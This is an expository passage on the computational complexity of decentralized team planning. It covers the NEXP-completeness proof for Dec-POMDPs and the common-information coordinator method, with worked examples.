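If agent 2 opens the left door, agent 1 does best to open it too, since listening gives −46 and opening the right door gives −100. The same holds with the roles reversed. Neither agent can improve the result alone, so the method stops immediately, with a total of −45 over three steps. Both agents would have to change together to reach the team optimum of 5.19.

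A joint policy that no single agent can improve is person-by-person optimal. Every team optimum has this property, but a joint policy can have it without being a team optimum. Mahajan and Mannan warn that a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the team optimum. In the table, lowering the −15 and the two −46 entries by the same amount can make the gap between the diagonal entries as large as one likes, while both remain person-by-person optimal. Nair and colleagues suggest restarting from random policies, which gives the method more chances to find the team optimum but doesn't guarantee that it will. They also point out that the version that finds best responses by exhaustive search could, in the worst case, go through every joint policy before it stops.

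*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) writes the person-by-person optimality conditions for Witsenhausen's problem as two coupled integral equations and solves them numerically. The solutions are linear for some parameters and nonlinear for others, as Witsenhausen had observed.

The person-by-person approach can sometimes narrow the search for a team optimum. If agent 1 has a best response of a certain form whatever agent 2 does, then some team optimum has that form too. Mahajan and Mannan give an example in which two devices share a channel, each can store one packet, and each sees the other's past transmissions. If packets arrive at the two devices independently, a device can always respond optimally using only the shared data and whether it holds a packet now. The planner can therefore ignore every policy that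 uses the device's earlier packet counts, but must still choose among the remaining joint policies.

### One step is already hard

Signalling requires at least two steps, because one agent has to act before the other observes. Planning can be hard even without signalling. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1982 that finding a team optimum is NP-hard even if two agents act only once, each on its own observation. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans showed in 1985 that a distributed detection problem is also NP-hard. In that problem, separate sensors must judge which of two hypotheses is true, and their readings are correlated even given the true hypothesis.

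One way to show that team problems can be hard is to encode another hard problem as one. The maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, starts with a network of points, some of which are joined by lines. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

For each line joining points $u$ and $v$, the corresponding team problem has four cards, $(u,v)$, $(v,u)$, $(u,u)$ and $(v,v)$. One card is drawn at random. Agent 1 sees only its first entry, agent 2 sees only its second, and each answers 0 or 1. The team scores 1 for equal answers if the entries are the same point, and 1 for different answers if they are different points.

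A planner who sees the whole card can score 1 every time, but the two agents generally cannot. Their best joint policy solves the maximum cut problem.

1. Suppose the agents' policies give different answers for some point $v$ that lies on $d$ lines. Then the team loses on all $d$ copies of the card $(v,v)$.
2. Change agent 2's answer for $v$ to match agent 1's. The team now wins on those $d$ cards. The only other cards affected are those that show $v$ to agent 2 and a different point to agent 1, and there are $d$ of them, so the team loses at most as much as it gains.
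3. Repeating this for every such point gives a joint policy that is at least as good, in which both agents use the same answers. These answers divide the points into two groups.
4. The team then wins on every card that shows one point twice, which is half of all cards, and on both of the remaining cards for each line that runs between the groups.

If $k$ of the $m$ lines run between the groups, the expected score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{k}{2m}$, so the best team policy makes $k$ as large as possible. In a triangle, at most two of the three lines can run between the groups, so the best score is 5/6. Finding the largest $k$ is the maximum cut problem, so a fast algorithm for one-step team problems would also solve maximum cut quickly.

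In this problem, finding a person-by-person optimum is easy, but finding the best combination of answers for both agents is hard. Given agent 1's answers, agent 2 can choose its best answer for each point separately by counting cards. Each improvement wins at least one more card, so the alternating method stops after at most $4m$ improvements.

The input to the card problem lists every card, so its length grows with the number of observations an agent might have to answer. In a Dec-POMDP, a short description of the transition and observation functions can generate exponentially many private histories, and each agent needs an action for every one. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues used this gap to prove that the problem is NEXP-hard.

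## The proof that the problem is NEXP-complete

NEXP is a class of yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues add a threshold $K$ to the planning problem and ask whether some joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP earns an expected reward of at least $K$. Finding the best possible reward is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing that reward with $K$ gives the answer.

Five classes of questions matter here. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, and exponential time grows like 2 raised to a fixed power of that length.

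| Class | A computer can answer the question | Complete planning problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | in polynomial time | finite-horizon MDP |
| NP | by guessing a solution and checking it in polynomial time | one-step team problem |
| PSPACE | with polynomial memory | finite-horizon POMDP |
| EXP | in exponential time | |
| NEXP | by guessing a solution and checking it in exponential time | finite-horizon Dec-POMDP |

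Each class contains all the classes above it. "Guessing" means that the answer is yes exactly when at least one guess passes the check. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved both entries for one agent. Bernstein and colleagues proved the last row, which holds for two or more agents, provided the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

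### Why the problem belongs to NEXP

The guess is a joint policy, written as one table per agent. Each table has one entry for every observation sequence of length less than the horizon $h$. If $h$ is smaller than the number of states, it is also smaller than the length of the problem's description, which includes a transition table covering every state. The tables are then at most exponentially long in the length of the description.

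To check the guessed joint policy, Bernstein and colleagues compute its value and compare it with $K$. They treat the policy as that of a single planner who receives all the observations, and compute a belief for each joint observation sequence. This gives a belief-state MDP with exponentially many states. Building this MDP and evaluating the policy in it take exponential time. The agents' dependence on each other's policies does not complicate the check, because the guess has already fixed every policy.

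The argument for membership in NEXP fails without the limit on the horizon. A horizon of one million takes only seven digits to write down, but an agent with two possible observations needs a table with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}-1$ entries. The table's size is doubly exponential in the number of digits of $h$. Bernstein and colleagues left tight upper bounds for arbitrary horizons as an open problem. The unrestricted problem is still NEXP-hard, because it includes all the restricted ones.

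### The tiling problem

Translating one NEXP-complete problem into Dec-POMDPs is enough to prove that they are NEXP-hard, and Bernstein and colleagues chose tiling. The input is the side length $n$ of a square board, a list $L$ of tile types, a list $H$ of the pairs of tiles that may stand side by side, and a list $V$ of the pairs that may stand one above the other. The problem is to decide whether the board can be filled, with tile 0 on the square (0,0), so that every horizontal pair of neighbors is in $H$ and every vertical pair is in $V$.

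The difficulty comes from writing the side length in binary. A side length of 1,024 takes 11 digits, but the board has 1,048,576 squares, and each extra digit roughly quadruples that number. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, notes that tiling is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete if the input gives the side length in unary, as a row of $n$ marks, because a filled board is then only polynomially longer than the input.

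Tiling can express every problem in NEXP because a board can record a computation. Each row of tiles represents the contents of a computer's memory at one moment, and the next row represents them one step later. The lists $H$ and $V$ permit only changes that the program allows. A board with exponentially long sides has room for an exponentially long computation, and a consistent tiling exists exactly when some guess makes that computation end in "yes".

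### From a board to a two-agent problem

The translation tests a tiling on two squares at a time. Each agent privately receives the address of a randomly drawn square and names a tile for it. If the squares are the same, the agents must name the same tile, and if the squares are neighbors, the tiles must be a permitted pair. Because neither agent knows which square its partner received, each must name a tile that would be right whether its partner has the same square or a neighboring one. Two agents that have memorized the same consistent tiling can always do this.

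The Dec-POMDP cannot keep both addresses in its state for the environment to compare at the end, because the state would need too many values. On the 1,024 × 1,024 board, each address has 20 bits, ten for the column and ten for the row, so a state holding both would need about $1.1\times10^{12}$ values. In general, it would need $n^4$ values, which is exponential in the number of digits of $n$. The translation has to run in polynomial time, which is too short to write down a transition table of that size.

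Bernstein and colleagues therefore have the environment send the addresses one bit per step without storing them in full. Comparing the addresses later requires the agents to repeat them, and the agents might lie. As a check, the state stores one bit of each address. On the large board, storing that bit's position and value multiplies the number of states by 40 for one agent and by 1,600 for both. Storing all the bits would make the state set exponentially large again.

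The process has five phases. The example in the last column comes from the paper and uses a 4 × 4 board, where an address has four bits. The first two bits give the column and the last two give the row, each with the lowest bit first.

| Phase | Steps if $n=1{,}024$ | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | The environment draws the position and value of one address bit for each agent. Each agent sees the draw for its partner's address, but not for its own. | Agent 1's third bit will be 1. Agent 2's second bit will be 1. |
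| Generate | 21 | Each agent receives its address bit by bit. All bits are random except the one already drawn. | Agent 1 receives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is square (1,1). Agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is square (2,1). |
| Query | 1 | Each agent names a tile, and the state records both tiles. | Agent 1 names tile 0, agent 2 names tile 1. |
| Echo | 20 | The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit. The team loses 1 if a remembered bit is wrong. The state keeps track of how the two addresses compare. | Both repeat their addresses correctly. The state records "side by side". |
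| Test | 1 | The team loses 1 if the tiles break the rule for the recorded comparison. | Tile 1 may stand to the right of tile 0, so the team loses nothing. |

The horizon is $4\log_2 n+4$, which is 12 for the small board and 44 for the large one. The team also loses 1 if an agent does something out of turn, such as naming a tile during the echo phase. No step earns a positive reward, so the total is at most 0, which is also the threshold $K$. If $n$ is not a power of two, the construction uses the next larger power and ignores the answers whenever an address falls outside the board.

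Comparing two addresses takes little memory because the agents repeat the bits from lowest to highest. Adding one to a binary number turns the ones at its low end into zeros, turns the next zero into a one, and leaves the rest unchanged. Any two consecutive column numbers therefore give zero or more (1,0) pairs, then one (0,1), and then only equal pairs. In the example, the column numbers are 1 and 2, and the agents repeat the pairs (1,0) and (0,1). If the column bits follow this pattern and the row bits are all equal, the squares are side by side. The state only has to record how far the pairs have followed the pattern.

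The number of states is therefore roughly proportional to the fifth power of the number of address bits times the square of the number of tile types. When the side length doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the number of address pairs grows 16-fold, while the number of states grows by about 60 percent.

Both agents have to name their tiles before the comparison starts. They can see its result as it develops, so they could otherwise choose tiles to fit it.

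### Why a total of zero requires a consistent tiling

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can earn 0 by memorizing it, with each agent naming the tile at its address and repeating the address truthfully. The tiling may be extremely hard to find. With three tile types, there are $3^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to fill the large board, a number with about half a million digits. This difficulty doesn't affect the proof, because the threshold question is only whether a good joint policy exists.

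The converse is harder to prove. Suppose some joint policy has an expected total reward of 0. Rewards are never positive, so the team must never receive a negative reward in any situation that has positive probability. Bernstein and colleagues use this to prove that the agents repeat their addresses truthfully, that their answers come from a single tiling, and that this tiling is consistent.

An agent that repeats a bit falsely risks a loss because it does not know which of its bits the state stores. Its partner does know, and could signal this by repeating a bit falsely, since both agents see the running comparison, which depends on what the partner repeats. But until one of the agents repeats a bit falsely, the comparison reveals nothing about which bits the state stores. On the large board, the first false bit is therefore the stored one with probability 1/20, and the team then loses 1.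 So under a policy that never loses, neither agent ever repeats a bit falsely.

A proof that the answers come from one tiling has to account for the single bit that each agent knows of its partner's address. In the example, agent 1 knows that agent 2's second bit is 1 and its own is 0, so it knows they are on different squares. Agent 2 knows that agent 1's third bit is 1, the same as its own, so it can't rule out that they are on the same square. Bernstein and colleagues call agent 2's situation dangerous.

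Suppose the two agents, each in a dangerous situation, name different tiles for the same square. These situations can occur together, and when they do, the agents repeat the same address, the state records that the squares are equal, and the team loses 1. So if a policy never loses, every tile that agent 1 names for a square when in danger must match every tile that agent 2 names for it when in danger, which means they are all the same tile. On the large board, an agent can be in danger in 20 ways on each square, or about 21 million ways altogether, but a policy that never loses gives only one answer per square, and these 1,048,576 answers form a tiling.

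This tiling must obey the rules. Two side-by-side squares are in the same row, so their row bits agree. With positive probability, the agents receive these two squares and the remembered bits are both row bits. Each agent then sees a bit that matches its own, so both are in danger and both answer from the tiling. If the two tiles were not a permitted pair, the team would lose 1 in the test phase. The same argument works for squares one above the other, which share their column bits. When both agents receive square (0,0), the test phase requires tile 0.

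A joint policy that earns 0 therefore exists if and only if a consistent tiling exists. Any algorithm that quickly answered the threshold question for Dec-POMDPs would quickly solve tiling, and therefore every other problem in NEXP.

### What changes if the addresses are public

Changing what the agents know shows which part of the construction makes the problem hard. Take two tile types, 0 and 1. Let $H$ contain only the pair (0,1), so the only tiles allowed side by side are 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Two tiles may stand one above the other if they are the same. No tile may stand to the right of tile 1, so three squares in a row cannot be filled, and a 4 × 4 board has no consistent tiling.

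Now suppose that both agents see both addresses before they name their tiles. If the squares are side by side, the agent on the left names tile 0 and the agent on the right names tile 1. In every other case, both name tile 0. They then repeat their addresses truthfully and never lose anything, although no consistent tiling exists. The same kind of strategy works for any tiling problem in which $H$ and $V$ each contain at least one pair, so the best reward no longer depends on whether the board can be tiled.

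With private addresses, the trick fails on the second square of a row. An agent there should name tile 1 if its partner is on the first square and tile 0 if its partner is on the third. If the only bit it knows of its partner's address is a row bit, it cannot tell these cases apart, so it must give the same answer in both. The agents therefore have to go back to using one tiling for the whole board.

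Allen also points out that if the agents in the proof knew both locations, they could fake a valid tiling. For the same reason, a 2008 proof by Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk about competing teams needs at least two agents on each team, since a team of one would know every address it was asked about.

The proof also relies on the agents not knowing which of their own bits the state remembers. If they knew, they could repeat those bits correctly and give false values for the others. The state would then record two distant squares, and the test phase would check nothing.

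The hardness comes entirely from dividing the observations between two agents. The five-phase problem is jointly observable, which means that the two agents' observations together determine the state exactly, including both remembered bits, both tiles and the progress of the comparison. Bernstein and colleagues call a problem with this property a decentralized MDP, or Dec-MDP, and their proof shows that Dec-MDPs are already NEXP-hard. If the agents pooled their observations at every step, the problem would be an ordinary MDP, which dynamic programming would solve in polynomial time.

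### How much time the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally because NEXP contains EXP, and some problems in EXP provably lie outside P. A polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would also solve those problems in polynomial time. By comparison, POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for them only if P ≠ PSPACE.

The claim that decentralized POMDPs take more than exponential time in the worst case assumes that NEXP is larger than EXP, which nobody has proved. If P = NP, then EXP = NEXP, because one can pad each input to a NEXP problem with exponentially many blanks, so that guessing and checking take only polynomial time in the new length. A proof that EXP and NEXP differ would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself settle whether EXP and NEXP differ.

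P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled several other famous questions in complexity theory. In a late November blog post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long. But Lance Fortnow, writing a week later in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime.

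The known exact methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but this is not a proved lower bound either. Until recently, the argument for it rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain NP-complete problems must be. The hypothesis implies that finding a maximum cut takes time exponential in the number $N$ of points, even for networks with few lines. The card problem turns such a network into a team problem, and if the agents receive their cards bit by bit, the horizon is only about $\log_2 N$. Time exponential in $N$ is then doubly exponential in the horizon. But OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an AI system in October 2026, so the argument has lost its support. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the disproof does not establish that P = NP. The disproof does not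 provide a fast algorithm for Dec-POMDPs either.

The theorem concerns only the worst case, but in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) took it to mean that optimal algorithms had mostly theoretical significance, and they turned to approximation.

### Approximate solutions

The tiling construction does not show that approximate planning is hard. The two addresses are independent, so on the large board the chance that they are equal, or neighboring in the order that the test checks, is only about 2.9 in a million. If two agents always name tile 0 and repeat their addresses truthfully, their expected reward is at least −0.000003, whether or not a consistent tiling exists. An algorithm that only had to come within 0.00001 of the best reward could therefore return this joint policy every time. Solving the tiling problem requires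 distinguishing an expected reward of 0 from one that may be only about $10^{-12}$ lower, which is the chance of drawing one particular pair of squares.

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) proved in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* that even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP is NEXP-hard. Their proof represents the agents as the provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a verifier with limited computing time sends random questions to several provers and accepts or rejects their answers. The provers try to make the verifier accept, but they cannot communicate with one another.

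László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that protocols with two provers can decide every problem in NEXP, a result that Bernstein and colleagues cite as related to their own. Protocols with one prover can decide only problems in PSPACE, so separating two provers raises the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP, as separating two agents does. If the answer to a problem is yes, the two provers have strategies that make the verifier accept every time, but if it is no, the verifier accepts with only a small probability, whatever they do. When a team's best reward reproduces this large gap, even a rough estimate of the reward is enough to decide the problem, so finding a rough estimate is as hard as finding the exact value.

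### Problems without a last step

If the process never ends, the threshold question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every Dec-POMDP. This follows from the single-agent case, which Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved undecidable in 1999. Their proof starts from a known result about probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent whose observations tell it nothing has to choose its whole sequence of actions in advance, which is like searching for such a string.

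Bernstein and colleagues extended this result to teams. A POMDP is a special case of a Dec-POMDP, so infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are also undecidable. To prove the same for Dec-MDPs, they added a second agent that sees the state but whose actions have no effect. The two agents' observations together then determine the state, as joint observability requires, but the agent whose actions matter knows no more than before.

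Approximation helps if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Everything after the first 66 steps then changes the total by less than 0.01, so a planner can find the best achievable total to within 0.01 by solving a problem with horizon 66. That problem is solvable in principle, although its worst cases are far beyond any computer. Garrido-Merchán notes that without discounting, even the approximate version of the single-agent problem is undecidable.

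### No short translation into a POMDP

The finite-horizon theorem also limits what can be gained by converting the team's problem into one for a single planner. If a polynomial-time procedure could turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP with the same best reward, the POMDP's description would be only polynomially longer, and a computer could solve it with polynomial memory. Every problem in NEXP would then belong to PSPACE. Garrido-Merchán concludes that no such procedure exists unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are equal. An exact translation into a single-planner problem exists, but unless those classes are equal, it must sometimes produce a problem more than polynomially larger than the original.

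## The coordinator who sees only what everyone knows

Nayyar and colleagues gave a general way to translate a team's problem exactly into a single planner's problem. The planner is a fictitious coordinator that knows only the common information. Because the coordinator cannot see what each agent knows privately, it gives each agent a prescription, which is a function from that agent's private information to an action, rather than choosing the action directly.

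### One decision with a common observation

The simplest case has two agents that each act once. Both see a common observation $y^*$, and each agent $i$ also sees a private observation $y_i$. The reward depends on a hidden state and both actions, and every variable has two possible values.

An agent's policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of $y^*$ and $y_i$, so each agent has $2^4=16$ policies, and a brute-force search evaluates all $16^2=256$ joint policies.

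The coordinator sees $y^*$ and then chooses one prescription per agent. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, as in the two-bit problem, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator compares these pairs separately for $y^*=0$ and $y^*=1$, so it evaluates 32 in all.

Treating the two cases separately loses nothing. Write $\gamma^0$ for the pair of prescriptions that the coordinator issues when $y^*=0$, $\gamma^1$ for the pair when $y^*=1$, and $\gamma^0(y)$ for the joint action that results when the agents apply $\gamma^0$ to their private observations $y=(y_1,y_2)$. The expected reward is

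$$\Pr(y^*{=}0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\gamma^0(y))\mid y^*{=}0\big]+\Pr(y^*{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\gamma^1(y))\mid y^*{=}1\big].$$

The first term depends only on $\gamma^0$ and the second only on $\gamma^1$, so the coordinator can maximize them separately. With four possible values of $y^*$ instead of two, the coordinator would compare 64 pairs, and brute force would compare 65,536 joint policies.

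Within each case, the coordinator still has to compare all 16 pairs, because each agent's best prescription depends on the other's.

*The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2014) adds a second step, at which the agents receive another common observation and another private observation each. Each agent now needs 4 table entries for its first action and 16 for its second, so the team has $2^{40}$ joint policies, about a trillion. The coordinator works backward from the second step, where it can face 64 situations, because there are four combinations of common observations and 16 pairs of prescriptions it may have issued at the first step. In each situation, it compares 256 pairs of prescriptions. That makes 16,384 comparisons, and the first step adds 32.

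The coordinator must account for its earlier prescriptions because the agents' first actions affect what they observe next. The same observation can mean different things after different prescriptions, as the unlit light did under different switching policies.

### Shared memory and local memory

In the general model, called partial history sharing, all agents can read a shared memory, which starts empty and holds the common information $C$. Each agent also has a local memory of its own past observations and actions. Its private information $P_i$ consists of this local memory and its current observation, and it chooses its action using $C$ and $P_i$.

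After acting, agent $i$ sends some of its private information and its latest action to the shared memory, following a fixed rule for which items to send. The shared memory adds the data $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ from all agents and never deletes anything. Another fixed rule determines which of the remaining items the agent keeps in its local memory. The state then changes, and every agent receives its next observation.

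Different rules give different information structures:

| What each agent sends | Common information | Private information of agent $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| each observation and action, $k$ steps late | everything up to $k$ steps ago | its own data since then |
| all its data, once every $k$ steps | everything up to the last exchange | its own data since the last exchange |
| each action at once, but no observations | all past actions | all its own observations |
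| nothing, and it keeps only its last $k$ steps | none | its own data from those steps |

The agents need not all follow the same rule. One might share its data after two steps and another after five.

In this model, each agent's observation depends on the current state and on noise that is independent across agents and steps. In a Dec-POMDP, observations can be correlated across agents and can depend on the last joint action, but the Dec-POMDP still fits the model if one includes the latest joint observation in the state.

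### The coordinator's problem is a POMDP

The first of the proof's five stages replaces the team with a coordinator and agents that make no decisions of their own. At each step, the coordinator looks at the shared memory, recalls its earlier prescriptions and issues new ones, $\gamma=(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n)$. Agent $i$, whose private information is $p_i$, takes the action $\gamma_i(p_i)$. The transitions, observations, rewards and sharing rules are unchanged.

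The second stage shows that the coordinator faces a POMDP, with these parts:

| Part of a POMDP | In the coordinator's problem |
|---|---|
| hidden state | the state $s$ and all agents' private information $p=(p_1,\dots,p_n)$ |
| action | the prescriptions $\gamma$ |
| observation | the newly shared data $z$ |
| reward | $R(s,\gamma(p))$, where $\gamma(p)$ is the resulting joint action |

In a POMDP, the current hidden state and action must determine the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation, whatever happened earlier. They do so here. The private information and the prescriptions determine the joint action $\gamma(p)$. Together with $s$, this action gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and joint observation $o$, and the sharing rules determine what the agents send and what they keep. Therefore

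$$\Pr(s',p',z\mid s,p,\gamma)=\sum_{o}T(s'\mid s,\gamma(p))\,O(o\mid\gamma(p),s'),$$

where the sum runs over the joint observations $o$ that, under the sharing rules, produce the new private information $p'$ and the shared data $z$.

The third stage applies the standard theory of POMDPs. The coordinator's belief $b(s,p)$ is the probability of the state and all private information, given the common information and the past prescriptions. It is called the common-information belief. When new data $z$ arrive, the coordinator updates it by Bayes' rule:

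$$b'(s',p')=\frac{\sum_{s,p}b(s,p)\,\Pr(s',p',z\mid s,p,\gamma)}{\Pr(z\mid b,\gamma)}.$$

The coordinator updates its belief as a single agent would, with the pair $(s,p)$ in place of $s$. The new data rule out any private information that would have led an agent to send something else.

In an application from the 2014 paper, a phone moves between the cells of a mobile network. The phone can register its location at a cost. When a call comes in, the network searches one cell after another until it finds the phone, and each cell searched adds a cost. The phone's current cell is private information, and the locations the network has already learned are common information. The coordinator prescribes which cells the phone should register in and the order in which the network should search.

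Suppose the phone is in cell A with probability 0.5, in B with probability 0.3 and in C with probability 0.2, and its prescription is to register only in C. If it does not register, it cannot be in C, and the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.625 and 0.375. If a call comes before the phone moves, the network searches 1.375 cells on average. If the prescription had been never to register, the probabilities would not have changed, and the average would have been 1.7.

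The dynamic program for the coordinator is

$$V_t(b)=\max_{\gamma}\Big[\sum_{s,p}b(s,p)\,R(s,\gamma(p))+\sum_{z}\Pr(z\mid b,\gamma)\,V_{t+1}(b')\Big],\qquad V_h=0.$$

The coordinator's Bellman equation looks like the one for a single agent, except that the maximum is over prescriptions instead of actions. For each belief, the coordinator has to jointly choose an action for every piece of private information that each agent might have.

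Backward induction works here because the coordinator's belief depends only on its own past actions and observations. An individual agent's belief does not, as we saw with the unlit light. The coordinator's prescription specifies an action for each value of agent 1's bit, so what agent 1 would have done with the other value is part of an action the coordinator has already taken.

Because the problem is a POMDP, standard POMDP algorithms apply. Nayyar and colleagues also simplify the belief $b$ by leaving out an agent's current observation when that observation depends only on the current state and noise, since the sensor model gives its probabilities.

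### The tiger problem with sharing one step late

The tiger problem with horizon 3 is small enough to solve this way by hand. Suppose the agents share their observations and actions one step late. At the first step, they have no private information, so a prescription is just an action. After that, each agent's private information is the last sound it heard. A prescription maps each of the two possible sounds to one of the three actions, so there are $3^2=9$ prescriptions per agent and 81 pairs to compare for each belief.

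Suppose both agents have listened twice. When the coordinator chooses prescriptions for the third step, each agent's first sound is common information and its second is private. If both first sounds came from the left, the coordinator is 97 percent sure that the tiger is on the left. Under the best pair of prescriptions, both agents open the right door whatever they heard second, and the team earns 17.886 on average. If each agent opened the right door only when its second sound also came from the left, and otherwise listened, the team would earn 15.34. If the first sounds disagreed, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and under the best pair both agents listen, which earns −2.

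At the second step, the agents have shared no sounds yet. Under the best pair of prescriptions, both listen again, whatever they heard first. This earns −2 at that step and $0.745\times17.886+0.255\times(-2)=12.815$ on average at the third. If an agent opened a door after hearing one sound, the team would lose more on average than it gained, and the tiger's position would reset. The first step earns another −2, so the total is 8.815, which rounds to the 8.82 given earlier for sharing one step late.

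### Why the agents need no coordinator

The fourth stage proves that the team can get exactly as much reward as the coordinator. First, the coordinator can imitate any joint policy. Agent $i$'s policy maps $C$ and $P_i$ to an action. Fixing the value of $C$ turns this policy into a function from $P_i$ to an action, which is a prescription. If the coordinator issues these prescriptions, the agents take the same actions as under the original policy.

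Conversely, the team can imitate any strategy of the coordinator without exchanging messages. All agents know the strategy before they start.

1. At the first step, the shared memory is empty and every agent knows this. Each agent can therefore work out the prescriptions for the whole team, and then applies its own prescription to its private information.
2. At the second step, every agent knows the newly shared data and remembers the first prescriptions. This is all the coordinator would know, so each agent can work out the second prescriptions.
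3. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

If the random events are the same in both systems, the states, observations and actions are too. The expected rewards are therefore equal, and an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal strategy for the team. Nayyar and colleagues say they introduced the coordinator only for conceptual clarity, since each agent can solve the coordinator's problem by itself.

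The agents must use the same solution, just as they needed the same convention in the light problem. If several solutions are equally good, the agents must agree beforehand on one, or on a rule for breaking ties.

Each agent also has to ignore its own private information while it works out the prescriptions. Suppose that in the tiger problem with sharing one step late, both agents' first sounds came from the left and agent 1's second sound came from the right. Agent 1 is only 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left. It must still use the coordinator's figure of 97 percent to find the prescriptions, because agent 2 does not know agent 1's second sound and will use that figure too. Agent 1 uses its second sound only when it applies its prescription, which here is to open the right door whichever side the sound came from.

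The fifth stage translates the solution back to the original problem. Some team optimum has the form

$$a_i=g_i(P_i,b),$$

so an agent does not have to remember all the shared data. It needs only its private information and the common-information belief, which it updates when new data arrive. The agents' own beliefs about the state usually differ, but they all compute the same $b$. An agent may not know which action its partner will take, but it knows the function that the partner will use to choose it.

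If the process never ends and later rewards count for less, the same approach gives an optimal rule $g_i$ that does not change over time, as long as the private information always comes from the same finite set. That condition excludes agents that share only their actions and remember all their observations, because their private information keeps growing.

### A single planner who knows less than the team

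The coordinator's problem is centralized because one planner makes all the decisions. But every agent knows at least as much as the coordinator, and together the agents may know far more. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, a planner who hears every sound immediately earns 13.02, while the coordinator earns 8.82 when sharing is one step late.

The difference of 4.20 comes from two situations. In one, which has probability 0.19, the first two sounds disagree and the second two agree. Someone who had heard all four would be 97 percent sure of the tiger's position and would have both agents open the other door, for an average reward of 17.886. The coordinator knows only the first two sounds and has both agents listen, for a reward of −2. This situation accounts for 3.78 of the difference.

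With probability 0.03, the first two sounds agree and the last two both contradict them, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Someone who had heard all four sounds would have the agents listen again, for a reward of −2. The coordinator has them both open the same door, and they earn −15 on average. This accounts for the remaining 0.42.

In both situations, the agents together have the data for a better decision but cannot share it in time. The reduction is exact because it preserves this limitation instead of giving the coordinator everyone's information, which would make the problem easier. The coordinator chooses functions that map each agent's private information to an action, and the number of such functions grows exponentially with the number of values that the private information can take.

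### What the assumptions are for

The shared memory never deletes anything, which gives the coordinator perfect recall. Suppose the agents in the light problem both see a coin toss and use it to choose their convention. After heads, agent 1 switches the light on if $x=1$, and after tails, if $x=0$. If both agents then forget the coin toss, agent 2 cannot tell what a lit light means. More generally, updating $b$ requires the previous belief and prescriptions, which the agents may be unable to reconstruct if they have lost some of the shared data. They can safely discard the raw data if they keep the current $b$, because it contains everything about the past that the coordinator needs.

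The local memory must not depend on the shared memory. Suppose an agent keeps its latest sound only if the shared memory $C$ contains an even number of sounds from the left. Its private information at the next step then depends on $C$ as well as on the current state, private information and prescriptions, so the pair $(s,p)$ no longer works as the hidden state. One could add $C$ to the hidden state, but the set of hidden states would then grow at every step. Nayyar and colleagues warn that this makes the problem more complex and is a particular obstacle when there is no last step.

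Because the rules for sending data are fixed, the prescriptions account for every choice the agents make. Agents can still choose their messages if the message is part of the action and the rules require that part to be shared. The prescription then determines which message an agent sends for each value of its private information.

The noise is independent from step to step for a similar reason. If the noise at one step affected the noise at the next, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include the earlier noise.

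### The person-by-person and designer's approaches

In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) distinguishes three general approaches to problems of this kind, the coordinator's and two older ones.

The person-by-person approach, which improves one agent's policy at a time, cannot show that the agents can replace the shared data $C$ with $b$. If agent 2's policy uses some detail of $C$ that $b$ leaves out, agent 1 may need the same detail to predict agent 2's action. Agent 1's best response then depends on all of $C$, and so does agent 2's best response to agent 1. The coordinator avoids this problem by changing both agents' policies together.

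Person-by-person reasoning can still remove irrelevant private information first, as it did with the earlier packet counts. In the phone example, the phone initially remembers every cell it has visited, but whatever the network's policy, the phone can respond optimally using only its current cell and the common information. Removing the earlier cells leaves a prescription with one entry per cell instead of one per path, and the coordinator's approach can then be applied.

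The designer's approach goes back to a 1973 paper by Witsenhausen. The designer chooses the whole joint policy before the process starts and receives no data while it runs. Dynamic programming still applies, but at each step the designer chooses functions that map $C$ and $P_i$ to actions, while the coordinator needs only functions of $P_i$ because it already knows $C$.

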